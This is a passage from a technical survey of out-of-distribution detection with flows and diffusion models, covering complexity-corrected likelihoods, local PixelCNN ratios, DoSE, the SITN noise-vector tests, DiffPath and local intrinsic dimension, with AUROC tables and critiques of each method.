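Serrà and colleagues avoid the second model by using an ordinary image compressor. A lossless compressor assigns each image a string of bits from which the image can be recovered exactly. If the string for x has length |C(x)|, the compressor implies a probability of 2 to the power −|C(x)|, because an efficient code gives short strings to probable inputs. Dividing by the number of dimensions D gives the complexity L(x) = |C(x)|/D, and the detection score becomes

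$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 m(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

The score is the number of bits per dimension (bpd) that the model uses for the image, minus the number that the compressor uses. Both are measured on the original pixel scale.

In an example with invented numbers, an ID image has 3.4 bpd under the model and compresses to 5.0 bpd, so its score is −1.6. An OOD image has 2.4 bpd under the model and compresses to 3.0 bpd, so its score is −0.6. The plain likelihood would rank the OOD image as more familiar. The corrected score correctly ranks it as more OOD, because the model's code is only 0.6 bpd shorter than the compressor's for the OOD image, compared with 1.6 bpd for the ID image.

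The correction works here because the OOD image compresses to 2.0 fewer bits than the in-distribution image, while its negative log-likelihood is only 1.0 bit lower. If the compressor had needed 4.2 bits for the OOD image instead of 3.0, the image's score would have been −1.8 and the ranking would have stayed wrong.

The example also shows a problem with one threshold that Serrà and colleagues suggest. They interpret S as a comparison between two equally probable models and propose calling an input OOD if S > 0. That rule would accept both images, since a good neural model usually needs fewer bits than PNG even on images unlike its training data. A threshold based on the ranked scores of held-out ID images avoids the problem, and Serrà and colleagues also mention using a quantile of the ID scores.

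They give strong evidence that complexity influences the likelihood. When they averaged random-pixel images over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image, the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size across all their datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compressed size alone, with large files counted as OOD, gave an AUROC of 0.077, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

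With the correction, Glow's AUROC rose to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA. The results depend heavily on the choice of compressor. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, a newer format that usually gives smaller files.

| Glow trained on | Foreign data (OOD) | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
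| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 is the best of the three compressors on house numbers but no better than chance on handwritten digits. The compressor is in effect a parameter, although Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, and there is no direct way to choose one without OOD data. For other kinds of data, such as sensor readings, a suitable compressor may not exist.

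The results look better than they are, partly because the ID images were the model's own training images, which tend to have somewhat higher likelihood than new ones. When Serrà and colleagues treated the CIFAR-10 test images as OOD, the corrected Glow score gave an AUROC of 0.618, although these images are in-distribution. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100 should therefore be compared with 0.618 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

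They also report that larger models do better, but most of the apparent gain probably comes from a switch of compressor from PNG to FLIF. The AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 when the depth of Glow doubles. The caption lists PNG as the compressor for all sizes, but in another of their comparisons the largest model scores 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF.

### A model that sees only nearby pixels

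Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh chose a reference that describes exactly what they believe all images share, namely local texture. Their full model, a PixelCNN, uses all earlier pixels to predict each new one, while their local model uses only earlier pixels within a distance h:

$$p_{\text{local}}(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\big(x_{ij} \mid \text{earlier pixels in the } (2h+1)\times(2h+1) \text{ window around } (i,j)\big).$$

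With h = 3, each prediction uses 24 neighbouring pixels. Both models learn from the same ID data, so the method needs neither other images nor a compressor. The score is log p_local(x) − log p_full(x). Images sampled from the local model have plausible texture but show no recognizable objects.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model (bpd) | Local model (bpd) | Gain from distant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
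| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 | −0.04 |

These numbers are some of the clearest evidence for the local-prediction account of the reversal. Nearly all of the likelihood comes from nearby pixels, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Access to distant pixels improves the likelihood on the training distribution by 0.13 bpd for CIFAR-10, or about 277 nats per image, but it barely helps on out-of-distribution images and slightly hurts on digits. The ratio isolates this small gain by removing the contribution of nearby pixels.

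Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also interpret the ratio p_full/p_local. If the full density is proportional to the product of a local and a non-local part, the ratio is the non-local part up to a constant. As h grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio approaches a constant.

Their FashionMNIST results for different windows show how fast this happens. At h = 1, using distant pixels improves the likelihood by 0.39 bpd on clothing and 0.04 bpd on digits, a difference of 0.35. The difference falls to 0.12 at h = 3 and 0.09 at h = 5. The smallest window gives the largest average difference, but it may not give the best AUROC, because a poor local model also leaves more unexplained variation between images.

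The assumption fails when OOD images differ from ID images only in local texture, as with sensor noise. The plain likelihood of a flow-matching model detects sensor noise almost perfectly, but the noise should lower the full and local likelihoods by similar amounts, so much of the signal would cancel.

The idea is also hard to carry over to continuous flows, because a velocity network with a small window does not give a local density. Information can spread by another window's width at every moment along the path.

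### One diffusion model at two ranges of noise

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) takes both terms from a single diffusion model. At low noise levels, the network must predict faint noise on a nearly intact image, which is easier if the image is plain. At high noise levels, only the coarse layout remains visible. The losses at low noise can therefore serve as the background term.

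Number the noise steps s from 0 for the clean image to T for pure noise. For a threshold k, the average loss over the steps up to k is

$$\mathcal{L}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s\le k} w(s)\,\big\|\hat\varepsilon(x_s,s) - \varepsilon\big\|_1,$$

where x_s is the noisy image, ε the added noise and ε̂ the network's prediction. The weight w(s) = 0.5 + s/T gives more influence to the high noise levels. Goodier and Campbell define the complexity-corrected likelihood ratio as L_k − L_T and expect it to be low for OOD images. The method needs one trained network, a choice of k and a few hundred or more network evaluations per image, but no ODE solve.

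The method's score is only loosely a likelihood ratio, because the loss uses absolute errors where the variational bound uses squared ones, and the part below k is not the log-density of any normalized model. The argument that entropy cancels therefore does not strictly apply, so the method has to be justified by its results.

| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
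| Full loss | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| Ratio with k = T/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Ratio with k = T/5 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Ratio with k = T/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The AUROC of 0.941 for the uncorrected loss looks as if it came from flagging low losses rather than high ones. Goodier and Campbell show that the average loss is higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN across the noise levels, so flagging high losses should give an AUROC below 0.5. Heng and colleagues got 0.091 on this pair with a diffusion model's variational bound, which becomes 0.909 if one flags the low losses instead.

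If so, the correction adds only about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to the score from flagging images that are too easy. In both pairs, the foreign images are also simpler. Based on figures from Serrà and colleagues, flagging small compressed files would already give 0.923 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A convincing test would have to include pairs in which the foreign images are more complex.

### Refitting the model and asking an ensemble

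Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a reference that changes with each input. One continues training the model on the single test image x, which gives a refitted density m_x, and computes

$$R(x) = \log m_x(x) - \log m(x).$$

Refitting the model to a familiar image raises the image's likelihood only a little, so a large gain marks the input as OOD. Xiao and colleagues developed the method for variational autoencoders, where one can refit only the image's compressed code and keep the generator fixed.

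A flow has no such natural limit. With enough optimization steps, it could put an arbitrarily narrow spike of density on any single image, so the result depends on when the optimization stops. Bomatter and colleagues also object to the amount of computation, since every input requires its own optimization. For a continuous flow, this is in addition to two ODE solves.

The *Watanabe–Akaike information criterion* (WAIC) replaces the reference with a penalty for disagreement. Choi and colleagues (2018) trained several models from different random starting points and scored each input by

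$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\log m_\theta(x)] - \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}[\log m_\theta(x)],$$

where the average and the variance run over the models θ, and a low value marks the input as OOD. The assumption is that models agree on familiar inputs and diverge on foreign ones. The original results were excellent, with an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA.

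Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five flow-matching models and got 0.332 and 0.450. They found that the variance was about the same for SVHN's house numbers as for CIFAR-10 images, so it carried almost no information. They suggest this is because flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the penalty also lowered the AUROC from 0.980 for a single model's likelihood to 0.745.

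The formula also subtracts a squared quantity, the variance, from an unsquared one, the average log-likelihood, so the result depends on the units. This weakness may have contributed. Suppose five models differ by a standard deviation of 0.05 bpd on a CIFAR-10 image with an average of 3 bpd. In bits per dimension, the variance is 0.0025 and hardly matters. In nats per image, it is about 11,000, which is larger in magnitude than the average log-likelihood of about −6,400. A random error of 0.03 bpd from the trace estimate would alone add about 4,000 to the variance, so anyone using WAIC with a continuous flow should at least use the same probe for all the models.

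### The 2026 retests

Bomatter and colleagues also retested the PNG correction on their flow-matching models. Kim and Yoon's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* retested it on Glow and on ResFlow, a flow made of invertible residual layers. Each cell gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, then that of the corrected score.

| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | Flow matching | ResFlow | Glow |
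|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 → 0.782 | 0.026 → 0.794 | 0.081 → 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 → 0.615 | 0.635 → 0.625 | 0.514 → 0.557 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 → 0.729 | 0.997 → 0.991 | 0.992 → 0.527 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 → 0.884 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.616 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 → 0.224 | 0.582 → 0.574 | 0.741 → 0.756 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 → 0.077 | 0.016 → 0.800 | 0.129 → 0.974 |

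The correction works on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair for which the method became known. The values for flow matching and ResFlow are close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues got with PNG. The correction is unreliable on other pairs, and it raises the AUROC in only 8 of the 18 cells.

Part of the damage arises because the score subtracts the compressed size with a fixed weight of 1. If a model's bpd rises by only 0.6 for each additional bit of compressed size, then S falls by 0.4 per bit, and the detector tends to classify complex images as in-distribution. A model trained on house numbers or faces can then no longer reject the more varied images in CIFAR-10, as happened with the flow-matching models. One can measure the slope of bpd against compressed size on held-out ID images before relying on the score.

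The last row is harder to explain. The plain likelihood ranks house numbers above faces in all three models. The correction fixes this for ResFlow and Glow but makes it worse for flow matching. Neither paper isolates the cause, and there are at least three possibilities.

The two groups may have prepared the faces differently. After the correction, the flow-matching model trained on CelebA tends to score both other collections as more familiar than faces, which means it saves the fewest bits over PNG on faces. That would make sense if PNG compressed the shrunken faces unusually well. Both groups reduced the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, but cropping and interpolation method affect how smooth the result is.

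The units may differ too. Bomatter and colleagues state that they expressed both terms in bits per dimension. Kim and Yoon describe subtracting a length in bits from a log-likelihood and mention no conversion. If their log-likelihood was in nats, which most software returns, the compressed size had 1.44 times its proper weight. In an invented example, house numbers lead faces by 1.0 bpd in likelihood and by 0.8 in compressed size. The correct score still ranks house numbers as more familiar, by 0.2. Without the conversion, their lead in likelihood shrinks to 0.69, which is less than 0.8, so the score correctly ranks faces as more familiar, but only because of the unit error.

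Finally, the models differ, and the choice of model alone can change the AUROC a great deal. ResFlow and Glow went through the same procedure in the same paper, but with SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the corrected AUROC is 0.991 for one and 0.527 for the other. Telling the three candidates apart would require the average bpd and the average compressed size of each collection, listed separately.

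Kim and Yoon retested the background ratio of Ren and colleagues as well, perturbing pixels with a probability of 0.2 throughout.

| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | ResFlow | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 0.108 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.183 | 0.515 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.446 | 0.855 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.087 | 0.988 |

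The ratio works with both flows on the top two pairs, which are the usual demonstrations, though its result on SVHN is slightly below the 0.912 that Ren and colleagues reported. On the other pairs, the outcome depends on the flow. The AUROC of 0.108 for Glow trained on SVHN means that training on perturbed house numbers usually lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images more than that of house numbers, the opposite of what the method assumes. A different perturbation rate for each pair might have helped, but choosing it would require examples of the out-of-distribution data.

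### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own method leaves the likelihood formula alone and changes the input. Since low entropy gives foreign data an unfair advantage, they raise the entropy by adding noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the OOD data only, they prove that the average lead of the ID inputs is at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2H(q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m),$$

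which grows with σ. In an experiment with Glow, noise of about 2.5 grey levels on the SVHN images was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1.

A real detector has no labels showing which inputs are foreign, so it can't select which ones to add noise to. Kim and Yoon's method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), uses a second network to estimate which inputs are foreign.

1. Pass every ID training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier that others have already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors. SPEM clips unusually large feature values.
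2. For a test image, compute the same features and find the largest cosine similarity λ to any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image, with α = 0.4 for ResFlow.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image and flag low values.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image with λ = 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 grey levels), and an image with λ = 0.75 gets 0.10 (about 25). The likelihood falls steeply as noise increases, so the less familiar image gets the lower likelihood.

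For ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raises the AUROC against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992, and against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.983. But the similarity λ alone, without the flow, gives 0.995 and 0.989. Over ten pairs of datasets, SPEM beats λ only once, by 0.0003, so it is unclear what the likelihood contributes.

A variant of the method suggests that the content of the test image contributes very little on these pairs. Kim and Yoon gave the flow pure noise instead of the image, with a standard deviation set by λ. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.994, slightly better than with the image. They read this as evidence that entropy affects the likelihood more than content does.

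Another, simpler interpretation is that the flow does little more than convert λ into another number that ranks images in nearly the same order. In 3,072 dimensions, the likelihood of pure noise depends almost entirely on its standard deviation, which depends only on λ.

Kim and Yoon acknowledge that SPEM does not surpass λ in these comparisons, and they designed a controlled test in which λ is weak. They replaced the measured similarities with random numbers drawn around 0.65 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers depend only on whether an image is ID or OOD. Alone they give an AUROC of about 0.76, so any improvement over that must come from the flow.

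| ResFlow trained on SVHN, tested against | Random λ alone | SPEM with random λ | Plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.759 | 0.816 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.999 |

The likelihood adds some information, so SPEM can do better than λ alone. But all three tests use SVHN as the training data, where the plain likelihood is already nearly perfect. Adding noise of 9 or 10 grey levels, scaled by a weak similarity, destroyed most of that ability. The tests don't show whether the likelihood also helps on pairs that it ranks in the wrong order, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it would presumably make detection worse.

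In a more realistic test, which used real similarities, Kim and Yoon trained on MNIST digits and used 15 kinds of corrupted digits as the foreign data. SPEM's largest gain over λ was 0.009, for changes in brightness (0.992 against 0.983), and its largest loss was 0.020, for changes in digit size (0.768 against 0.788). For most of the other corruptions, the two differed by less than 0.003. Computing λ takes one pass through a classifier and a search through the stored features, so on this evidence the flow adds considerable computation and improves detection very little.

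## Scores from the noise vector, the path and local geometry

The corrections so far compare the likelihood with something from outside the model, such as a second density, a compressor or a classifier's features. Several detectors use other quantities that the model itself provides. Solving the ODE for one image gives the likelihood, the two terms that make it up, the noise vector, and the whole path from image to noise. The network's derivatives also describe the shape of the density around the image.

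### Density of states

Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues introduced, extends typicality from one number to several. For a flow, the numbers are the log-likelihood, the base log-density of the noise vector and the volume term. The detector computes all three for the training images. It then smooths the values of each into a one-dimensional density by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training value. The detection score of a new image is

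$$S(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log q_j\big(s_j(x)\big),$$

where s_j(x) is the j-th number and q_j its smoothed density. A number that is rare among the training images raises the score, whether it is unusually high or unusually low.

In a continuous flow, the divergence integral replaces the volume term. DoSE then needs no computation per image beyond the likelihood, but it first requires running many training images through the flow (Bomatter and colleagues used 10,000).

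DoSE gets an AUROC of 0.802 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, barely above the 0.790 of plain typicality. The two methods differ by 0.03 or less on five of the six dataset pairs. On the sixth, CelebA against SVHN, DoSE raises the AUROC from 0.656 to 0.776.

The gains are probably small because the three numbers are redundant. The log-likelihood is the base term minus the divergence integral, so any two of them determine the third. If the noise vectors are close to Gaussian, the base term also varies very little between images, so the divergence integral tracks the log-likelihood almost exactly and DoSE counts the same information twice. Because DoSE fits a separate density to each number, it also can't detect an image whose numbers are each ordinary but never occur together.

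DoSE does better than typicality on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an average AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.69. But it is at chance on fog (0.49) and, like typicality, it scores many plain CIFAR-10 images with constant backgrounds as among the most anomalous.

The original DoSE results were much better. Heng and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.955 against SVHN and 0.995 against CelebA for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. With flow matching, the AUROC against CelebA is 0.432. The choice of model may explain part of this gap, but a difference in how the faces were shrunk or cropped could also produce it.

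### Testing whether the noise vector looks like noise

A perfect flow turns ID images into draws from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions. The coordinates of each draw are independent, so the noise vector of a single 32 × 32 colour image is a sample of 3,072 numbers from N(0, 1), which is enough for an ordinary statistical test on that image. Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs two such tests.

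One checks whether the entries have the right distribution. Sort them so that z₍₁₎ is the smallest and z₍D₎ the largest, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The Anderson–Darling statistic is

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

The Anderson–Darling statistic measures the squared gap between the observed and expected distribution functions, with extra weight on the tails. For a sample from N(0, 1), it averages 1 and exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. It increases when the sample's mean, variance or shape differs from that of N(0, 1).

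The other test looks for dependence between entries. The power spectrum P(k) measures how strongly each frequency k is present in the noise vector:

$$P(k) = \frac1D\left|\sum_{n=1}^{D} z_n e^{-2\pi i kn/D}\right|^2, \qquad S_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } P}{\text{mean of } P}.$$

For independent Gaussian entries, the values of P follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so S_CV is close to 1. A repeating pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies, which raises S_CV.

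Both tests detect the kind of noise vector that Wang and colleagues constructed to defeat typicality. If 3,072 entries alternate between 1 and −1, S_AD is about 550 instead of 1 because only two values occur, and S_CV is about 55 because all the power is at one frequency.

Wang and colleagues had proposed a related test in the same 2020 paper. It transforms the image into a sequence that would be white noise if the image came from the model. It then adds up the squared autocorrelations ρ_l², where ρ_l is the correlation between entries that lie l places apart, up to a chosen maximum lag L. The spectral test is closely related. By Parseval's theorem,

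$$S_{\mathrm{CV}}^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{D-1}\rho_l^2,$$

if one treats the sequence as circular. So S_CV covers every lag, and the user doesn't have to choose L, which is the reason Bomatter and colleagues give for preferring it.

Covering every lag makes the test less sensitive to weak correlation between neighbours. A correlation of 0.05 between adjacent entries is nearly three standard errors from zero in a vector of this length, so a test of that lag alone would detect it. The same correlation adds only 0.005 to S_CV², which varies by about 0.036 from one pure-noise vector to the next.

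To combine the two statistics, SITN replaces each with its rank among ID calibration images, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and takes the larger fraction as the detection score. This score needs its own calibration because, if the statistics were independent, 9.75% of ID images would have at least one of them in the top 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration set, using one half to rank the statistics and the other to set the threshold.

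Their bound on the resulting error is very loose. With 5,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, it allows a false alarm rate 13 percentage points above the nominal one. The rank-based p-value gives a much better guarantee. Once the first half has fixed the score, the second half is an ordinary calibration set, so the false alarm rate is at most α on average.

SITN does not use the divergence, so the solver only has to map the image back to noise and needs no Jacobian products. Computing the two statistics takes negligible time.

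| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.776 | 0.986 |

None of the pairs shows a reversal. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average AUROC is 0.85. SITN is especially good where likelihood is poor, scoring 0.97 on JPEG compression (0.45 for likelihood) and 0.90 on motion blur (0.26). It is weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64), and it detects Gaussian noise less well than likelihood does (0.91 against 1.00). The two statistics complement each other, since S_AD responds more to changes in brightness and S_CV responds more to motion blur and pixelation.

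The method fails on flat backgrounds. A large patch of one colour remains visible in the noise vector, and S_AD flags it. This happens with plain CIFAR-10 images as well as with house numbers, causing false alarms. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net architecture is the cause. Overall, though, they found hardly any relation between the SITN score and the PNG size of CIFAR-10 images, whereas likelihood, typicality and DoSE depended strongly on PNG size.

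### From a collection of images to a single one

Bomatter and colleagues justify the method by noting that, for a perfect flow, the noise vectors follow the standard Gaussian if and only if the images follow the ID distribution. This is true of distributions, but a detector has to classify individual images. Suppose the OOD data consist of a thousand copies of one ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. Their noise vectors are identical, so they don't follow a Gaussian distribution, yet that one vector passes every test. More realistically, the ID distribution may occasionally produce hazy photographs of trucks. A collection of such photographs is OOD, but each can have an ordinary noise vector.

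The inference is safer for images that the ID distribution could not have produced. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, a flow for data with standard deviation s maps x to x/s. If the training images have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in some direction and an OOD image is 0.1 from their mean in that direction, its noise value there is 100. A perfect flow would therefore map such an image far outside the Gaussian's shell, and the length of the noise vector would be enough to detect it.

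Trained flows don't seem to work like this. The flows that Osada and colleagues studied mapped images of house numbers to the shell. In these images, SITN mostly detects visible structure that the network failed to turn into noise, such as checkerboard patterns and leftover patches of background. The same failure causes the false alarms on flat CIFAR-10 images. The good results may therefore depend on this particular network's errors, and a better flow would not necessarily make a better detector.

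A vector can also pass both tests without being Gaussian noise. For example, if its second half repeats the first half with randomly flipped signs, the entries still have roughly the right distribution and almost no autocorrelation, although the magnitudes in the second half are redundant.

Bomatter and colleagues analyse the miss rate for one artificial family of OOD data, whose noise vectors follow a Gaussian with standard deviation a instead of 1. Their formula wrongly weights each image by its own length instead of the length of its noise vector, and it lacks a factor of ½ in the exponent. Their conclusion still holds after both errors are corrected. Detection depends on S_AD, because S_CV does not change when all entries are scaled by the same factor.

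### The speed and curvature of the path

DiffPath, proposed by Heng and colleagues, assumes the opposite, that OOD images do reach approximately Gaussian noise. Any difference between ID and OOD images must then lie in the path from image to noise. The method also doesn't need a model trained on the ID data. It uses a single diffusion model, trained on ImageNet or CelebA, for every detection task.

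1. Carry the image to noise along the probability flow ODE in ten steps.
2. At each step, record the noise ε̂ that the network predicts and the change in ε̂ since the previous step, divided by the length of the step.
3. Combine the values along the path into a few summary numbers.
4. Fit a density to these numbers for ID training images, and flag new images where the density is low.

After the image is rescaled, ε̂ equals the velocity along the path, so its length measures speed and its rate of change measures curvature. The full rate of change also includes two terms with Jacobian products, which Heng and colleagues leave out to save computation.

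With the ImageNet model, speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Curvature alone gave 0.965 on that pair but only 0.394 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Lengths also discard sign, so DiffPath could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their own negatives (0.500), whose paths mirror the originals. The recommended version therefore uses six numbers: the sums of the entries, of their squares and of their cubes, for both ε̂ and its rate of change. It separates the images from their negatives with an AUROC of 0.994.

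Over twelve pairs of datasets, the six-number version averaged 0.850 with the ImageNet model and 0.931 with the CelebA model. An untrained network averaged 0.501, so the model must be trained, though not necessarily on the ID data. The CelebA model's higher average comes mainly from the pairs that include CelebA, its training dataset. Neither model reliably separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (0.580 and 0.590).

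The theory supports DiffPath less than it appears to. Heng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions equals an integral of the squared difference between their ε̂ fields. Computing that integral requires a model for each distribution, while DiffPath evaluates one model and compares lengths. Two fields can have the same length everywhere but point in different directions, as with the negatives.

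The two premises are less contradictory than they seem. Heng and colleagues judged by eye, from a few examples, that foreign images end up as noise, and they mention that some of the results retain features of the original image. A vector can look like noise and still fail a test on its 3,072 entries. If the entries follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.95, nobody would see the difference, but S_AD would average about 3, above the 5% cutoff of 2.5. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the contrast to their use of deterministic flows instead of random diffusion, but DiffPath also follows the deterministic ODE, so that can't be the explanation. The training data and the number of solver steps are more plausible explanations.

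Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, apply the same idea to proteins with a small molecule (a ligand) bound to them. Their diffusion model learns the atoms' three-dimensional positions and chemical types together. For the OOD data, they removed seven whole protein families from the training set and confirmed with standard measures of structural similarity that few close relatives remained.

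Likelihood did fairly well on these data. The average log-likelihood fell in eight of nine cases as the test sets became less similar to the training data, and it correlated with the errors of a separate network that predicts how strongly the molecules bind. But the test sets' log-likelihoods overlapped heavily with the training data's. One protein family with simple interactions also looked in-distribution, so the preference for simple inputs is not limited to images.

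Graber and colleagues then added 18 features of the path, such as how directly it runs to the noise and how abruptly the velocity changes nearby. They reasoned that training data constrain the flow well along ID paths and poorly elsewhere, so OOD paths should be more erratic. With the added features, the detector also recognized the family that likelihood had missed. However, it needs a rule for weighing the nineteen numbers. A classifier can learn the weights from examples, but these must include OOD samples, and the classifier may then fail on kinds of OOD data it has not seen.

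Diffusion models also allow detectors based on reconstruction error. These detectors add noise to an image or mask part of it, use the model to restore it, and flag the image if the restored version differs too much from the original.

### Local intrinsic dimension

None of these detectors directly addresses the earlier puzzle of how a region can have high density yet produce no samples. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to dimension. A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay among likely points. It is 2 where the likely points form a surface, like a sheet of paper in a room, and 1 where they form a curve, like a thread.

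Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component resembles a sheet, with width σ in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third. The OOD component resembles a thread, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it has only a small share δ of the mass. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

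With δ = 0.001, σ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the density at the centre of the thread is about 100 times higher, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Each further missing dimension multiplies the ratio by σ/ε. If the widths differ by a factor of 10 and the OOD data have 100 fewer dimensions, the factor is 10^100, so the OOD region can have the higher density even when its share of the mass is far too small to show up in a sample.

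The dimension also has a direct effect on the likelihood of a continuous flow. Let x̂ again be the network's guess at the clean image behind a slightly noisy one. In a direction where the data vary much more than the noise, the guess follows the input, and its derivative is close to 1. In a direction where they vary much less, the guess ignores the input, and the derivative is close to 0. The sum of the derivatives is therefore roughly the local dimension d(x). Putting this into the earlier formula for the divergence gives

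$$\operatorname{div} v \approx -\frac{D-d(x)}{1-t}$$

near the data. Of two images whose dimensions differ by 100, the simpler one gains about 230 nats each time the noise shrinks by a factor of ten.

For a layered flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the Jacobian of the map from noise to data. The Jacobian's singular values measure how much the map stretches or shrinks a small ball of noise in each direction. The estimate is the number of singular values above a threshold τ, which excludes directions in which the ball shrinks to almost nothing.

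To estimate the dimension with a diffusion model, a little noise is added to the image more than D times and the score is computed at each noisy copy. At low noise, the score points back towards the likely region, at right angles to it, so the score vectors span the directions that lead out of the region. The estimated dimension is D minus the number of large singular values of the matrix made from these vectors. For data along a horizontal line in the plane, all the scores are vertical, so one singular value is large and the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. In a variance-preserving model, half of each noisy copy is added to its score to allow for the drift.

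The results depend on τ. Kamkari and colleagues choose it so that the average estimate for 80 training images matches a simpler estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This method needs no OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised the flow's AUROC to 0.936, from 0.730 with a fixed τ of 10⁻¹⁰.

The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its dimension are both high enough. There is little probability mass near an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. The table compares the AUROCs of the plain likelihood and this two-threshold rule for a neural spline flow (a layered flow with more flexible coupling layers than Glow) and a diffusion model.

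| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.878 |
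| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |

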